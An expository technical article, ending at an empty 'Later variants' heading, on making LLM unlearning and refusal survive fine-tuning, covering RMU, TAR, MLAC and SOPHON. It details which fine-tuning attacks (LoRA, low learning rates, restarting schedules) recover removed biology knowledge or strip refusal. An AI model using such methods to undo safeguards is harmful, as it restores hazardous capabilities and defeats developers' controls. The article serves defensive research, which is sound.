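# Tamper-resistant training, noise injection and distillation as ways to make unlearning survive fine-tuning

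## Why fine-tuning brings back what unlearning took out

Machine unlearning is further training meant to remove specific knowledge or a capability from a trained model while leaving everything else in place. It first drew attention as a way to comply with privacy law. When someone asks a company to delete their records, the company wants a model that behaves as if it had never seen them. The aim has widened with large language models, the systems behind chatbots. These models learn by predicting the next word across very large amounts of text, some of which is relevant to biological weapons or breaking into computers. A developer would like to release a model that can teach cell biology but can't help anyone make a virus more transmissible.

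The two alternatives to unlearning have well-known problems. Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous questions, but the knowledge stays in the weights (the billions of numbers that training adjusts), and people keep finding prompts that extract it. Developers can also filter out dangerous text before training starts, but Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, consider this impractical at the scale and precision required. Unlearning was meant to achieve roughly the same result as filtering with a fraction of the effort, but it is usually reversed by fine-tuning, a short run of extra training on a small dataset. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, could undo state-of-the-art unlearning within 16 training steps.

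Researchers have since tried to make unlearning survive fine-tuning by training against simulated attacks, pushing the model's internal representations toward noise, and copying an unlearned model's behaviour into random or damaged weights. Much of this work draws on three simpler methods.

### Three losses

To make a model unlearn something, a developer needs a forget set of text representing what the model should lose and a retain set representing what it should keep. For biology, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, built the forget set from research papers. They also collected a retain set of ordinary biology but used Wikipedia text instead, because a retain set too close to the forget set risked teaching the unwanted material back. The risk of relearning was therefore present during unlearning, before any attack on the model.

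Training lowers a number called the loss, and an unlearning loss has one term for each dataset. Gradient difference (GradDiff) is the most direct version:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GradDiff}}(\theta) = -L_{\text{forget}}(\theta) + L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, and each $L$ is the ordinary cross-entropy loss, which is high when the model gives a low probability to the word that comes next. The minus sign reverses learning on forget text, so each update makes the true next word less likely. Many implementations add a coefficient on the retain term, and setting it to zero gives plain gradient ascent. The method's weakness is that cross-entropy has no upper limit, so training can keep raising the loss on forget text indefinitely, and the model can lose its general command of language as a result.

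Entropy maximisation (MaxEnt) gives the forget term a place to stop:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MaxEnt}}(\theta) = L_{\text{uniform}}(\theta) + L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

$L_{\text{uniform}}$ is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It compares the model's prediction on forget text with a uniform distribution over the vocabulary, and it is zero when every word is equally likely. Taken in one direction, the divergence equals the logarithm of the vocabulary size minus the entropy of the prediction, so minimizing it maximizes entropy, which is how MaxEnt got its name. GradDiff instead lowers the probability of the right answer.

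Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) leaves the output alone and works on activations, the intermediate numbers that pass from one layer of the network to the next. Tian and Zhou, in *A Robust Unlearning Method with Adaptive Knowledge Guidance and Memory Preservation*, write its loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_f}\frac{1}{L_f}\sum_{t \in x_f}\lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t) - c\,u\rVert_2^2 \;+\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x_r}\frac{1}{L_r}\sum_{t \in x_r}\lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t) - M_{\text{frozen}}(t)\rVert_2^2$$

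$M(t)$ is the activation at one chosen layer for token $t$ (a word or piece of a word), $x_f$ and $x_r$ are texts from the forget and retain sets, and $L_f$ and $L_r$ are their lengths. The first term moves activations on forget text toward a random direction $u$, scaled up by $c$. The second term, weighted by $\alpha$, keeps activations on retain text close to those of a frozen copy of the original model. In Zephyr-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model used in much of this research, the chosen layer is the seventh. When the text turns to a forbidden subject, later layers then receive activations they can't use.

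### What the benchmarks measure

Most of the evidence comes from two multiple-choice tests. WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, measures what a model has forgotten. It has 3,668 questions (1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry), each with four options, so guessing scores 25%. The questions ask about precursors, components and topics close to the truly dangerous material, but not about that material itself. Li and colleagues checked this design by testing two models on 122 biology questions that they had judged too sensitive to publish. Both models scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, before and after unlearning, which makes the public set a fair stand-in.

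MMLU measures the knowledge the model has kept after unlearning. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) introduced it as a set of 57 tasks across the humanities, sciences and professions. Students collected the questions from freely available sources, including practice exams.

RMU looks excellent when judged by its WMDP and MMLU scores. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) reports that the public RMU version of Zephyr-7B scored 29.9% on the biology part of WMDP, compared with 64.4% for the original model, while MMLU fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. Evaluators usually take whichever of the letters A to D the model rates most probable, so a model's knowledge can still show up in its score even if it would decline to answer.

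Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge needed for misuse, but that a high score doesn't make a model dangerous, since it may be unable to combine the facts into a plan. The point about high scores seems right, but the one about low scores assumes that answers to held-out questions are enough to show what knowledge remains. *K-Bench* (2026) attributes this assumption to weight-based unlearning methods in general. A score near 25% shows that the model no longer picks the right letter when asked in the usual way, but its weights may still hold the answer.

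A model can also score 25% because it is broken. When Che and colleagues applied GradDiff to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, its score on WMDP biology fell from 70% to exactly 25%. The model often struggled with basic fluency, and its score on MT-Bench, which grades long written answers on a scale of 0 to 1, fell from 0.78 to 0.13. The damage was less obvious on MMLU, where it fell from 64% to 52%. An average score can also hide losses in subjects close to the one removed. With the early form of RMU that Li and colleagues tested, the model kept most of its MMLU score but did much worse on virology and computer security, the two subjects closest to what they had set out to remove.

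### Who moves first

Li and colleagues designed RMU for models behind an interface, where the company keeps the weights. If a customer fine-tunes such a model on harmful data, the company can unlearn again before it serves the fine-tuned model. It is a little unfair to blame RMU for failing once an attacker holds the weights, since its threat model never included that.

Once a model's weights are published, the attacker moves last, because the defender can't patch or recall the model. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024) describes the setup that most later work assumes. The defender acts once, before release, and wants a model that scores well on both a safety metric (here, error on WMDP) and a capabilities metric (here, MMLU accuracy). The attacker can then change the weights without restriction, and the defender wants the safety score to stay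 high afterward.

The capabilities metric keeps the problem from being trivial, because it rules out overwriting the whole network with noise, which would resist tampering perfectly but leave the model useless. The problem isn't hopeless either, because the attacker has a limited budget. Tamirisa and colleagues give 500 steps of fine-tuning as an example and assume that the attacker won't spend a significant fraction of the compute used for pretraining, since anyone with that much could train their own model without safeguards. "Tamper-resistant" therefore always means resistant up to some budget, and a defence that withstands 500 steps might fail well before the attacker's compute approaches that used for pretraining.

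### How a relearning attack works

A relearning attack uses ordinary fine-tuning to try to recover what unlearning removed, and it requires no knowledge of how the unlearning was done. The evaluator loads the unlearned weights and chooses some text to train on. As the model predicts each next word, the training software calculates how every adjustable weight should change to make the correct word more likely, then shifts the weights slightly in that direction. After a number of these steps, the evaluator runs WMDP again and compares the score with those of the original model and the unlearned model before fine-tuning.

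Whoever holds the weights chooses the fine-tuning settings. The learning rate sets the size of each update. A schedule changes that rate during the run, often with a warm-up that raises it from near zero so that the first updates don't damage the model. The optimizer turns raw gradients into updates, for instance by averaging over recent steps. Full fine-tuning changes every weight, whereas LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices, which takes far less computing power. The attacker also chooses the batch size, the number of steps and the training text. Tamirisa and colleagues varied all of these settings across 26 attacks on biology knowledge. On average, the attacks raised the score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 31.2% to 64.9% when it had been unlearned with RMU, and from 33.2% to 65.8% when it had been unlearned with their version of entropy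 maximisation. The undefended model scored 70.5%.

A defence is better judged by its worst case than by its average, because someone who wants the knowledge back can try many fine-tuning settings and keep the best result. Lee and colleagues therefore run several learning rates and report the highest recovery. Two tests of RMU on Zephyr-7B show how much the settings can matter. Tian and Zhou fine-tuned on ten forget-set examples and reached a score that works out at 48.4% on WMDP biology. Łucki and colleagues, in their best run with only five forget-set examples, reached 62.4%, almost the original model's score. The first figure alone would make RMU look considerably more robust than it is, although the comparison isn't clean because the two teams may have used different RMU checkpoints.

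The fine-tuning text doesn't have to come from the forget set either. With ten examples from the retain set, Łucki and colleagues brought RMU to 61.6% while lowering MMLU by less than two points, and with a thousand they fully restored the original performance. They call these examples unrelated to the hazardous knowledge, but *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports no recovery from irrelevant samples. It found full recovery from a small number of forget-set or closely related samples, even when the samples came from one WMDP domain and the questions from another. The papers may disagree partly because of what they count as unrelated, since a retain set that includes general biology shares no examples with the forget set but is still fairly close to it in subject. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) suggests that format matters instead. In its experiments, texts in the same format brought the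 forgotten answers back even though they were about different people or things, while texts about the same ones in a new format did not. It is still unsettled which property of the data causes the recovery.

Prompting recovers far less unlearned knowledge than changing the weights does. In the comparison by Che and colleagues, the best of five prompt-based attacks raised scores from 26% to 34% for models unlearned with RMU and from 25% to 27% for those unlearned with GradDiff. The best attack on weights or activations raised them to 57% and 67%. Seven of the eight unlearning methods had scores between 57% and 71% after the most effective attack on each.

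### Suppression and removal

None of this proves that the knowledge remained in the model after unlearning, because fine-tuning also teaches new things. A model that had never read any virology would also improve at WMDP after fine-tuning on enough virology papers. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) separates two goals that the word "unlearning" often blurs: suppression, which hides a capability but leaves its machinery in the weights, and removal, which leaves nothing behind that would speed up relearning. The two can look identical from the outside before an attack.

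Fast relearning suggests that unlearning left some of the knowledge in place, but judging speed requires a baseline. One possible baseline is a model trained from scratch on data that excludes the unwanted material. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) put such a model through the same relearning run as the unlearned models, and the unwanted answers remained hard to extract from it throughout. That resistance is a target for unlearning methods.

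A model's score on forgotten material can also rise because fine-tuning repairs general damage to the model. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) describes a Zephyr-7B that gradient ascent had badly damaged. Under a relearning attack, it regained 0.165 on the forgotten material, while its general accuracy rose from 26% to 55%. The fine-tuning had partly repaired the whole model, so one can't count the gain on forgotten material as the return of targeted knowledge.

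Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, found a way to tell recovery from teaching without training a second model from scratch. Their starting point is a strict definition. Take a question that nobody could answer by reasoning, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. If unlearning has really removed the answer, the final weights should come out the same, apart from random variation in training, whichever year had been the true one. In symbols, with $Y$ the answer, $\theta$ the weights after the original training and $U$ the unlearning procedure, removal means

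$$I(U(\theta), Y) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another.

Nobody can directly compute how much unlearned information remains in a language model's weights, so researchers estimate it with an attack. They choose facts that don't help anyone guess one another and unlearn all of them. They then split the facts at random into two sets, $T$ and $V$, fine-tune the unlearned model on $T$, and test it on $V$. The attack never shows the model any facts from $V$, so if accuracy on $V$ recovers, those facts must still have been in the weights.

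Each run used 628 facts for retraining ($T$) and 157 for testing ($V$), mostly with Llama 3 8B. The facts came from 20th-century events and their years, MMLU categories with little in common, and a version of WMDP cut to 785 questions to remove overlaps. Unlearning used plain prose, while retraining and testing used multiple-choice questions, so that a model couldn't pass by forgetting only one format. The unlearning methods were GradDiff, RMU and training on wrong answers, each tuned to lower accuracy on the retain set by no more than 5%. The measure was accuracy on $V$ after retraining, divided by the accuracy the original model reached after the same retraining. For facts learned in pretraining, this ratio was at least 88% in every case. Even when RMU was made strong enough to reduce retain accuracy to 25%, retraining still brought back much of the forgotten material.

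Two controls make this result persuasive. In the first, Deeb and Roger invented names and birth years that were not in the model's training data, then trained the model on $T$. Its best accuracy on $V$ was 31.2%, not far above guessing, so training on $T$ doesn't teach the facts in $V$. This check matters because they chose the learning rate by accuracy on $V$ itself, which slightly inflates the attack's measured accuracy. In the second, they made sure the facts were hidden rather than removed by teaching the birthdays to the first half of the layers and then unlearning with only the second half. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining quickly raised it to 83%.

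The invented birthdays also produced the one real exception. When the researchers fine-tuned a whole model on them and then unlearned them in the usual way, further fine-tuning still recovered most of the birthdays after RMU, but less than 35% after GradDiff or training on wrong answers. An earlier version of the preprint had reported recovery here too, but the result changed after a reviewer's question led the researchers to find and fix duplicate names in the data. They suspect that facts learned in a brief fine-tuning run are less deeply embedded and easier to remove. If so, benchmarks that teach a model fictional facts and then remove them will make unlearning look more robust than it is for knowledge from pretraining. However, the researchers tried only one such dataset.

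Deeb and Roger acknowledge two limits of their test. It needs independent facts, so it can't cover a skill like programming, where every example helps with every other. And failure to recover $V$ doesn't establish removal, because a method might hide each fact separately, so that undoing the hiding for $T$ would do nothing for $V$. The second limit applies to one of the few good results since. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) took a model unlearned with its own method, JensUn, retrained it on two of five forgotten topics, and asked it 60 questions about the other three. The model got 3 right after 200 steps and 9 after 1,000. That is much less recovery than Deeb and Roger's results would suggest. It may reflect real removal, but the result would look the same if JensUn had hidden each topic separately.

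## Training against simulated fine-tuning attacks

The losses used in GradDiff, MaxEnt and RMU are computed from the model's current behavior and don't account for later fine-tuning. A developer can account for it during training by fine-tuning a copy of the model, measuring how much of the removed knowledge returns, and adjusting the original weights so that less returns next time. This approach comes from meta-learning, which optimizes a model for how it will perform after further training.

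### Meta-learning in reverse

Model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which Finn, Abbeel and Levine introduced in 2017, looks for starting weights from which a model can learn new tasks quickly. It uses two nested loops. The inner loop copies the current weights and fine-tunes the copy on one task for a few steps. The outer loop measures how well the copy does on fresh examples of that task, then changes the starting weights so that the next copy will do better. With a single inner step of size $\alpha$, the objective is

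$$\min_\theta \sum_i L_i\big(\theta - \alpha \nabla L_i(\theta)\big)$$

where $L_i$ is the loss on task $i$. The loss is measured at the fine-tuned weights, but the outer loop changes $\theta$, the weights before fine-tuning.

A defender wants weights from which a model learns certain tasks slowly. Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, kept MAML's two loops and reversed the outer one for harmful tasks. They call their goal task blocking: the model should stay useful for its intended purpose, but anyone who fine-tunes it for a harmful one should gain nothing over starting with random weights. They measure the remaining advantage as

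$$\mathcal{E}^{n}_{\text{data}}(\theta) = \max_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \mathcal{M}\big(f(\theta, D_n)\big) - \max_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \mathcal{M}\big(f(\theta^r, D_n)\big)$$

Here $f$ is a fine-tuning procedure from the set $\mathcal{F}$ of procedures within the attacker's budget, $D_n$ is a dataset of $n$ examples, $\theta^r$ is a set of random weights, and $\mathcal{M}$ is performance on the harmful task. The two maxima make this a worst-case measure, since each uses the best procedure that the search finds for its starting point. A value of zero or less means that pretraining does not help the attacker.

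Henderson and colleagues call their algorithm meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC). Its inner loop fine-tunes a copy of the model on the harmful task for $K$ steps. The algorithm also trains the attacker's output layer and learning rate, which makes the simulated attack stronger over time. The outer loop then changes the original weights to raise the copy's loss on the harmful task, averaged over the $K$ steps, and to lower the original model's loss on the task it should keep. On tasks with only two possible answers, a model can reach a very high loss by getting every answer wrong, but an attacker could then flip the answers. MLAC therefore recalibrates the attacker's outputs before calculating the loss.

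The researchers tested MLAC on BERT-tiny, a very small language model, using professional biographies. The model was meant to stay good at identifying a person's profession but resist learning to identify their gender. The researchers first replaced all the pronouns with "they" and "their", because otherwise even a model with random weights could learn gender to over 90% accuracy from ten examples. After 50,000 steps of MLAC, they searched for the best attack with 50 fine-tuning trials, then repeated the search six times with different seeds and subsets of the data. The protected model learned gender about as well as a model with random weights, whatever the size of the attacker's dataset.

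The inner loop seems to have made the difference. An older method, equivalent to MLAC with no inner steps and no recalibration, erases gender information from the model's representations, but it had no apparent effect once the attacker fine-tuned. With 16 inner steps, MLAC kept performance near random even though the attacker could train for up to 1,000 steps. This was the first sign that a short simulated attack might protect against a much longer real one.

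The experiment still covers only one binary task on a tiny model, and Henderson and colleagues left newer fine-tuning methods such as adapters to later work. By their account, MLAC moves the weights to a place where gradient descent on the harmful task is likely to get stuck in a poor local optimum, which falls short of removing the capability. They acknowledge that an attacker could escape by resetting part of the network, although this would lose some of the benefit of pretraining.

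Deng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *SOPHON*, applied the same idea to image classifiers and to diffusion models, which generate images. Their objective is

$$\min_\theta \; -\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}_A,\, \phi \sim \Phi}\, \mathcal{L}\big(\phi(f_\theta(x))\big) \;+\; \mu\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}_S}\, \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x)\big)$$

where $f_\theta$ is the model, $\mathcal{D}_A$ is data from the restricted domain, $\mathcal{D}_S$ is data from the original one, and $\phi$ is a fine-tuning strategy drawn from a set $\Phi$. The first term raises the loss that remains after fine-tuning, and the second, weighted by $\mu$, keeps the loss on ordinary data low. SOPHON alternates between the two. It simulates up to 50 rounds of fine-tuning, starting either from the whole model or from everything except its final layer, and adds up the errors after every round. Deng and colleagues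 report that fine-tuning a protected model for a restricted task took about as much effort as training from scratch, or more, and that this held for five optimizers and various learning rates and batch sizes.

They also found that ordinary cross-entropy made the defensive training unstable. Gradient descent settles when its gradients shrink as it nears its goal. The gradients of cross-entropy shrink this way when training lowers the loss, but not when training raises it. They therefore switched to losses whose gradients shrink as the suppression succeeds, including one that pushes predictions toward a uniform distribution, as MaxEnt does.

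### How TAR works

Tamirisa and colleagues brought this approach to large chat models with Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). They first apply an ordinary unlearning method, then train the resulting model against simulated attacks.

The initial unlearning method, which they call Random Mapping, gives every token in the vocabulary its own fixed random vector. It then trains the model so that its activations on forget text line up with those vectors:

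$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{TR}}}\left[1 - \left|\frac{h_\theta(x)\cdot r(x)}{\lVert h_\theta(x)\rVert\,\lVert r(x)\rVert}\right|\right] + \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}(\theta;\mathcal{D}_{\text{retain}})$$

Here $h_\theta(x)$ are the activations, $r(x)$ are the random vectors for the tokens in $x$, $\mathcal{D}_{\text{TR}}$ is the forget data, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}$ is the usual next-word loss. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between $h_\theta(x)$ and $r(x)$, so the first term is smallest when they lie along the same line. RMU moves all forget text toward one random direction at one layer, whereas Random Mapping uses a different direction for each token and acts on every layer.

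The second stage has its own two loops and solves

$$\min_\theta \; \lambda_{\text{TR}}\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}\sim\mathcal{A}_{\text{train}}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta);\mathcal{D}_{\text{TR}})\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta;\mathcal{D}_{\text{retain}})$$

Each outer step begins by drawing an attack from a small set, $\mathcal{A}_{\text{train}}$. For biology, the set has six attacks, which combine two learning rates with three choices of text: two collections of biology text, and a sequence that starts with retain text and then switches to forget text. All six use full fine-tuning with the same optimizer and batch size, and none has a warm-up.

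The inner loop applies the chosen attack to the model for 64 steps, which gives the attacked weights, $\text{attack}(\theta)$. TAR then calculates the tamper-resistance loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ at those weights. This loss is low when the attacked model still predicts forget text poorly. The researchers used 80% of the forget data for the simulated attacks and the rest to calculate this loss, so it reflects what the attack recovers in general rather than whether the model has memorised a few training passages.

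Running separate attacks of many lengths at every outer step would be very slow, so TAR uses each run to cover several lengths. A 64-step attack passes through the weights that shorter attacks would have produced, and TAR can measure the loss at regular points during it, such as after every fourth step. These measurements aren't independent, but they make the defence cover the early part of an attack as well as its end.

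The defender now has to decide how to change the original weights, and this is where TAR makes its largest approximation. One can write the attack as a shift added to the weights:

$$\text{attack}(\theta) = \theta + \text{attack}'(\theta)$$

Let $g$ be the gradient of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ at the attacked weights, and let $J$ be the derivative of the shift with respect to $\theta$. By the chain rule, the exact gradient at the original weights is $(I + J)^{\top} g$. Computing the $J^{\top} g$ term requires differentiating through all 64 updates of a model with eight billion parameters. TAR instead sets $J$ to zero, a shortcut known as a straight-through estimator, and applies $g$ directly to the original weights. This is equivalent to assuming that the attack would shift the weights by the same vector wherever it started.

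*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) gives an upper bound on the error of this kind of shortcut. Suppose the simulated attack has $T_{\text{train}}$ steps, the real one has $T_{\text{test}}$, which is at least as many, and both use the same data and a small learning rate $\eta$. The error, as a fraction of the true gradient, is then at most

$$\sigma(\theta) \le \eta\big(M_{-}T_{\text{test}} + M_{+}G\,(T_{\text{test}} - T_{\text{train}})\big) + O(\eta^2)$$

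$M_-$ and $M_+$ limit how sharply the gradients of the attacker's and defender's losses can change, and $G$ limits how large the attacker's gradient can be compared with the defender's. The second term shrinks as the simulated attack gets longer, and disappears when it is as long as the real one. The first term keeps growing with the length of the real attack, however well the defender prepares. TAR simulates 64 steps and its evaluators usually run 500, so both terms apply. The bound suggests that longer simulations should help but won't make the shortcut exact. It can't be used to predict when the defence will fail.

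The second half of TAR's objective protects the model's other abilities:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{retain}}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}(\theta,x) + \lVert h_\theta(x) - h_{\theta_{G_0}}(x)\rVert_2^2\big]$$

Its first term rewards correct next-word predictions on retain text. The second compares the model's activations on that text with those of the model as it was when the second stage began, $\theta_{G_0}$, and penalises the difference. TAR calculates this loss at the original weights, because the defender only needs the model to be useful as released. The outer step ends by combining the two gradients:

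$$\theta_i = \theta_{i-1} - \eta\,(\lambda_{\text{TR}}\,g_{\text{TR}} + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,g_{\text{retain}})$$

TAR then discards the attacked copy and samples another attack. The main experiments repeat this 750 times. They weight the tamper-resistance gradient four times as heavily as the retain gradient for biology and cybersecurity, and three times as heavily for chemistry.

### Why TAR maximises entropy

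MLAC's outer loop raises the same cross-entropy loss that the attacker is trying to lower. Tamirisa and colleagues tried this on a language model and found two problems. Raising cross-entropy can make training diverge, as Deng and colleagues had found with images. The model also learned to resist only the start of an attack. The attacker's loss exploded during the first few inner steps, then fell quickly and stayed low for the rest of the run. Capping the cross-entropy didn't solve this second problem, so the lack of an upper limit can't fully explain it.

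The defender now uses negative entropy as its loss instead of cross-entropy, while the attacker still fine-tunes with cross-entropy. The defender tries to keep the model's predictions on forget text spread evenly over the whole vocabulary after the attack. Llama-3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so entropy can't exceed the natural logarithm of that number, about 11.76. A model that gives every token the same probability also has a cross-entropy of 11.76, and the attacker can't lower this without making the predictions less even. By the end of training, the simulated attacks made little progress at any of their 64 steps.

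In one test, the effect lasted well beyond 64 steps. Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned their protected model on biology text for 1,000 steps, and the attacker's loss never fell below 7, which corresponds to a probability of roughly one in a thousand for the correct token. The same attack broke LLMU, an unlearning method that raises the loss on forget text, in fewer than 20 steps. Versions of TAR trained with longer inner loops (8, 16, 32 and 64 steps were tested) kept the attacker's loss higher for longer, which agrees with what Henderson and colleagues had seen in BERT-tiny. Tamirisa and colleagues have since narrowed their claim to attacks of about 500 steps, after outside researchers found that results at 1,000 steps changed with the order of the training data.

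### Results on Llama-3-8B

Tamirisa and colleagues made separate TAR versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They attacked the biology model in 26 ways and the other two in 24, and ran every attack with three random seeds. The scores in the table, except those in the last column, are accuracy on the relevant part of WMDP, where random guessing gives 25%.

| Domain | No defence | RMU after attacks (average) | TAR before attacks | TAR after attacks (average) | TAR after the most effective attack | MMLU, undefended → TAR |
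|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 64.9% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 68% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 46.0% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 38% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 42.2% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 36% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

On average, TAR does far better than RMU in all three domains. No earlier unlearning method had kept a chat model's biology score near 35% across such a varied set of attacks. However, TAR lowers MMLU accuracy by an average of 10.6 points, even though the researchers left out the MMLU subjects related to each removed domain. RMU lowers it by less than two points on the same measure.

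A developer can change the balance between general knowledge and tamper resistance by adjusting the tamper-resistance weight, $\lambda_{\text{TR}}$. Reducing it from 4 to 1 in the biology model raised MMLU by 7.8 points, from 54.7% to 62.5%, but also raised the average biology score after attacks by 4.7 points, from 35.2% to 39.9%.

An experiment tested each stage without the other. With only the first stage, Random Mapping, the model's biology score was 27.3% before attacks and 61.6% after them. With only the second stage, the simulated attacks, the score was 47.3% before attacks and 35.5% after. The second stage therefore provides nearly all of the tamper resistance, while the first keeps the model from answering the questions before any attack.

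Fine-tuning on biology oddly lowered a model's biology score from 47.3% to 35.5%, probably because the attacks damaged the whole model. Tamirisa and colleagues note that whenever the full version of TAR kept its WMDP score low after an attack, its accuracy on retained subjects was also low. They consider this acceptable because keeping the model useful after tampering is the attacker's problem. That is reasonable if the aim is to hinder misuse, but a score of 25% after an attack may reflect damage to the whole model rather than missing knowledge.

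This fragility could also affect people with harmless aims, who would have to keep forget-set material out of their fine-tuning data or risk ruining the model. Fine-tuning on an unrelated subject appears to be safe. When the researchers trained the biology model on economics, its economics score rose from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its WMDP score rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. They didn't report a similar test for a subject close to the removed one, such as medicine, where accidental overlap would be more likely.

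Tamirisa and colleagues also adapted MLAC and SOPHON to language models. Their version of MLAC averaged 50.6% on biology after attacks, with MMLU down to 49.1%. Their version of SOPHON averaged 28.3% on biology, better than TAR's score, but its MMLU score was 27.2% before any attack, barely above guessing. They tuned it at length without getting a usable model. Henderson and colleagues had designed MLAC for BERT-style classifiers, and Deng and colleagues had designed SOPHON for image models, so these results are stronger evidence for TAR's changes than against the original work.

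### What the average hides

Tamirisa and colleagues found that most attacks recovered almost none of the biology knowledge and a few recovered most of it, so the average of 35.2% does not represent a typical attack. Eighteen of the 26 attacks left the model between 24% and 30%, while the other eight brought it to between 43% and 68%, with a mean of about 55%. The next table groups the attacks by how they differ from the basic run on forget text. Most rows hold two attacks that differ only in learning rate.

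| What the evaluators changed | TAR | RMU |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (fine-tuning on forget text) | 25%, 25% | 65%, 57% |
| Retain text instead of forget text | 24%, 24% | 68%, 60% |
| Biology text that TAR had never seen | 24%, 24% | 71%, 70% |
| Forget text and retain text in sequence | 30%, 28% | 66%, 54% |
| Optimizer: Adadelta | 43%, 44% | 58%, 68% |
| Optimizer: schedule-free AdamW | 25%, 28% | 68%, 64% |
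| Optimizer: gradient descent with momentum | 24%, 25% | 70%, 70% |
| Much lower learning rate (without and with warm-up) | 60%, 61% | 66%, 67% |
| Warm-up at ordinary learning rates | 25%, 25% | 62%, 60% |
| Learning rate that repeatedly falls and restarts | 53%, 52% | 65%, 64% |
| Batch size (four attacks) | 24% to 28% | 55% to 65% |
| LoRA instead of full fine-tuning | 68%, 62% | 70%, 69% |

TAR's protection carries over to some attacks that its training did not include. It held against new biology text, different batch sizes, a warm-up and two new optimizers, but failed against other changes that any experienced user might make for ordinary reasons. The most effective attack used LoRA, which is popular because it needs less memory and compute than full fine-tuning. TAR's simulated attacks had all used full fine-tuning. LoRA raised the biology score to 68%, only two points less than the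 same attack reached against RMU.

The average depends heavily on which attacks the evaluators chose. If half of the 26 had used LoRA or a low learning rate, TAR's average would have been far higher, with no change to the model. Some of the attacks were also weak. The two that used gradient descent with momentum left LLMU at 27% and 30%, although nearly all the others broke it, so surviving those two is weak evidence of robustness. As with RMU, the worst case is a better guide than the average. In biology, the average attack on TAR recovered about 22% of the gap between guessing and the undefended model, while the most effective one recovered about 95%.

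The results look better in the other two domains, where the most effective attacks reached 38% in chemistry and 36% in cybersecurity, closing a little over half of the gap in each. But the undefended model scored much lower on these subjects, so there was less to recover. These worst-case figures are averages over three seeds, so a single run could have done better or worse.

The LoRA result also suggests that TAR suppresses much of the knowledge instead of removing it. The attack used forget text, so some of the gain could be new learning. But the same text brought the model back almost to its original score with one fine-tuning method and left it at chance with another, which is hard to explain unless much of the knowledge was still in the weights.

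Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that TAR is less reliable against LoRA and some unfamiliar learning rates. They suggest that future work could easily fix this by adding the missing attacks to training, and offer one experiment as evidence. Early versions of TAR failed against attacks that combined forget text and retain text. When the researchers added a simulated attack of this kind to training, the average score after the two corresponding test attacks fell from 58.7% to 29.7%. The test attacks began with forget text, whereas the simulated attack began with retain text, so the defence had learned to resist more than an exact copy of the training attack.

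The new simulated attack also helped against attacks other than the two it targeted. The average across all 26 test attacks fell from 44.9% to 35.2%, and the two targeted attacks account for only about two points of that drop. The other 24 became less effective by about eight points on average. This is the best evidence in the paper that a more varied training set makes TAR more robust in general.

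Still, it seems premature to call the remaining repairs easy. The researchers did not report adding LoRA to the training set, and they don't say how many more attacks TAR could train against before its already reduced MMLU score fell again. Such repairs also work only against attacks that the defender knows about before release.

### A weaker result for refusal

With a different tamper-resistance loss, TAR can protect other safeguards. Tamirisa and colleagues used it to preserve refusal, a model's trained tendency to decline harmful requests. The simulated attacks fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on harmful answers. The outer loop used direct preference optimization (DPO), a loss that trains a model to favour one answer over another, so that the attacked model would still prefer a refusal to a harmful answer. This version had only 100 outer steps.

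By the end of training, the model almost always preferred the refusal throughout the simulated attacks. Real attacks were much more successful. After five attacks with a different set of harmful conversations, the model complied with 63.9% of harmful test requests on average, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary Llama model after the same attacks. (The paper's main text gives 61.7% for TAR, but both of its tables give 63.9%.) An advantage of under nine points after an attack is too small to justify TAR's drawbacks. TAR raised compliance before any attack from 14.7% to 31.4% and lowered the model's MT-Bench score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of ten.

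The five attacks differed only in learning rate, warm-up and batch size, so this was an easier test than the one for biology. The gap between the simulated and real attacks may have come from the change of dataset, since the simulated attacks all used a single collection of harmful answers. It may also have come from the choice of loss. The researchers point out that DPO, unlike maximising entropy, doesn't necessarily keep the attacker's loss flat.

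### Later variants

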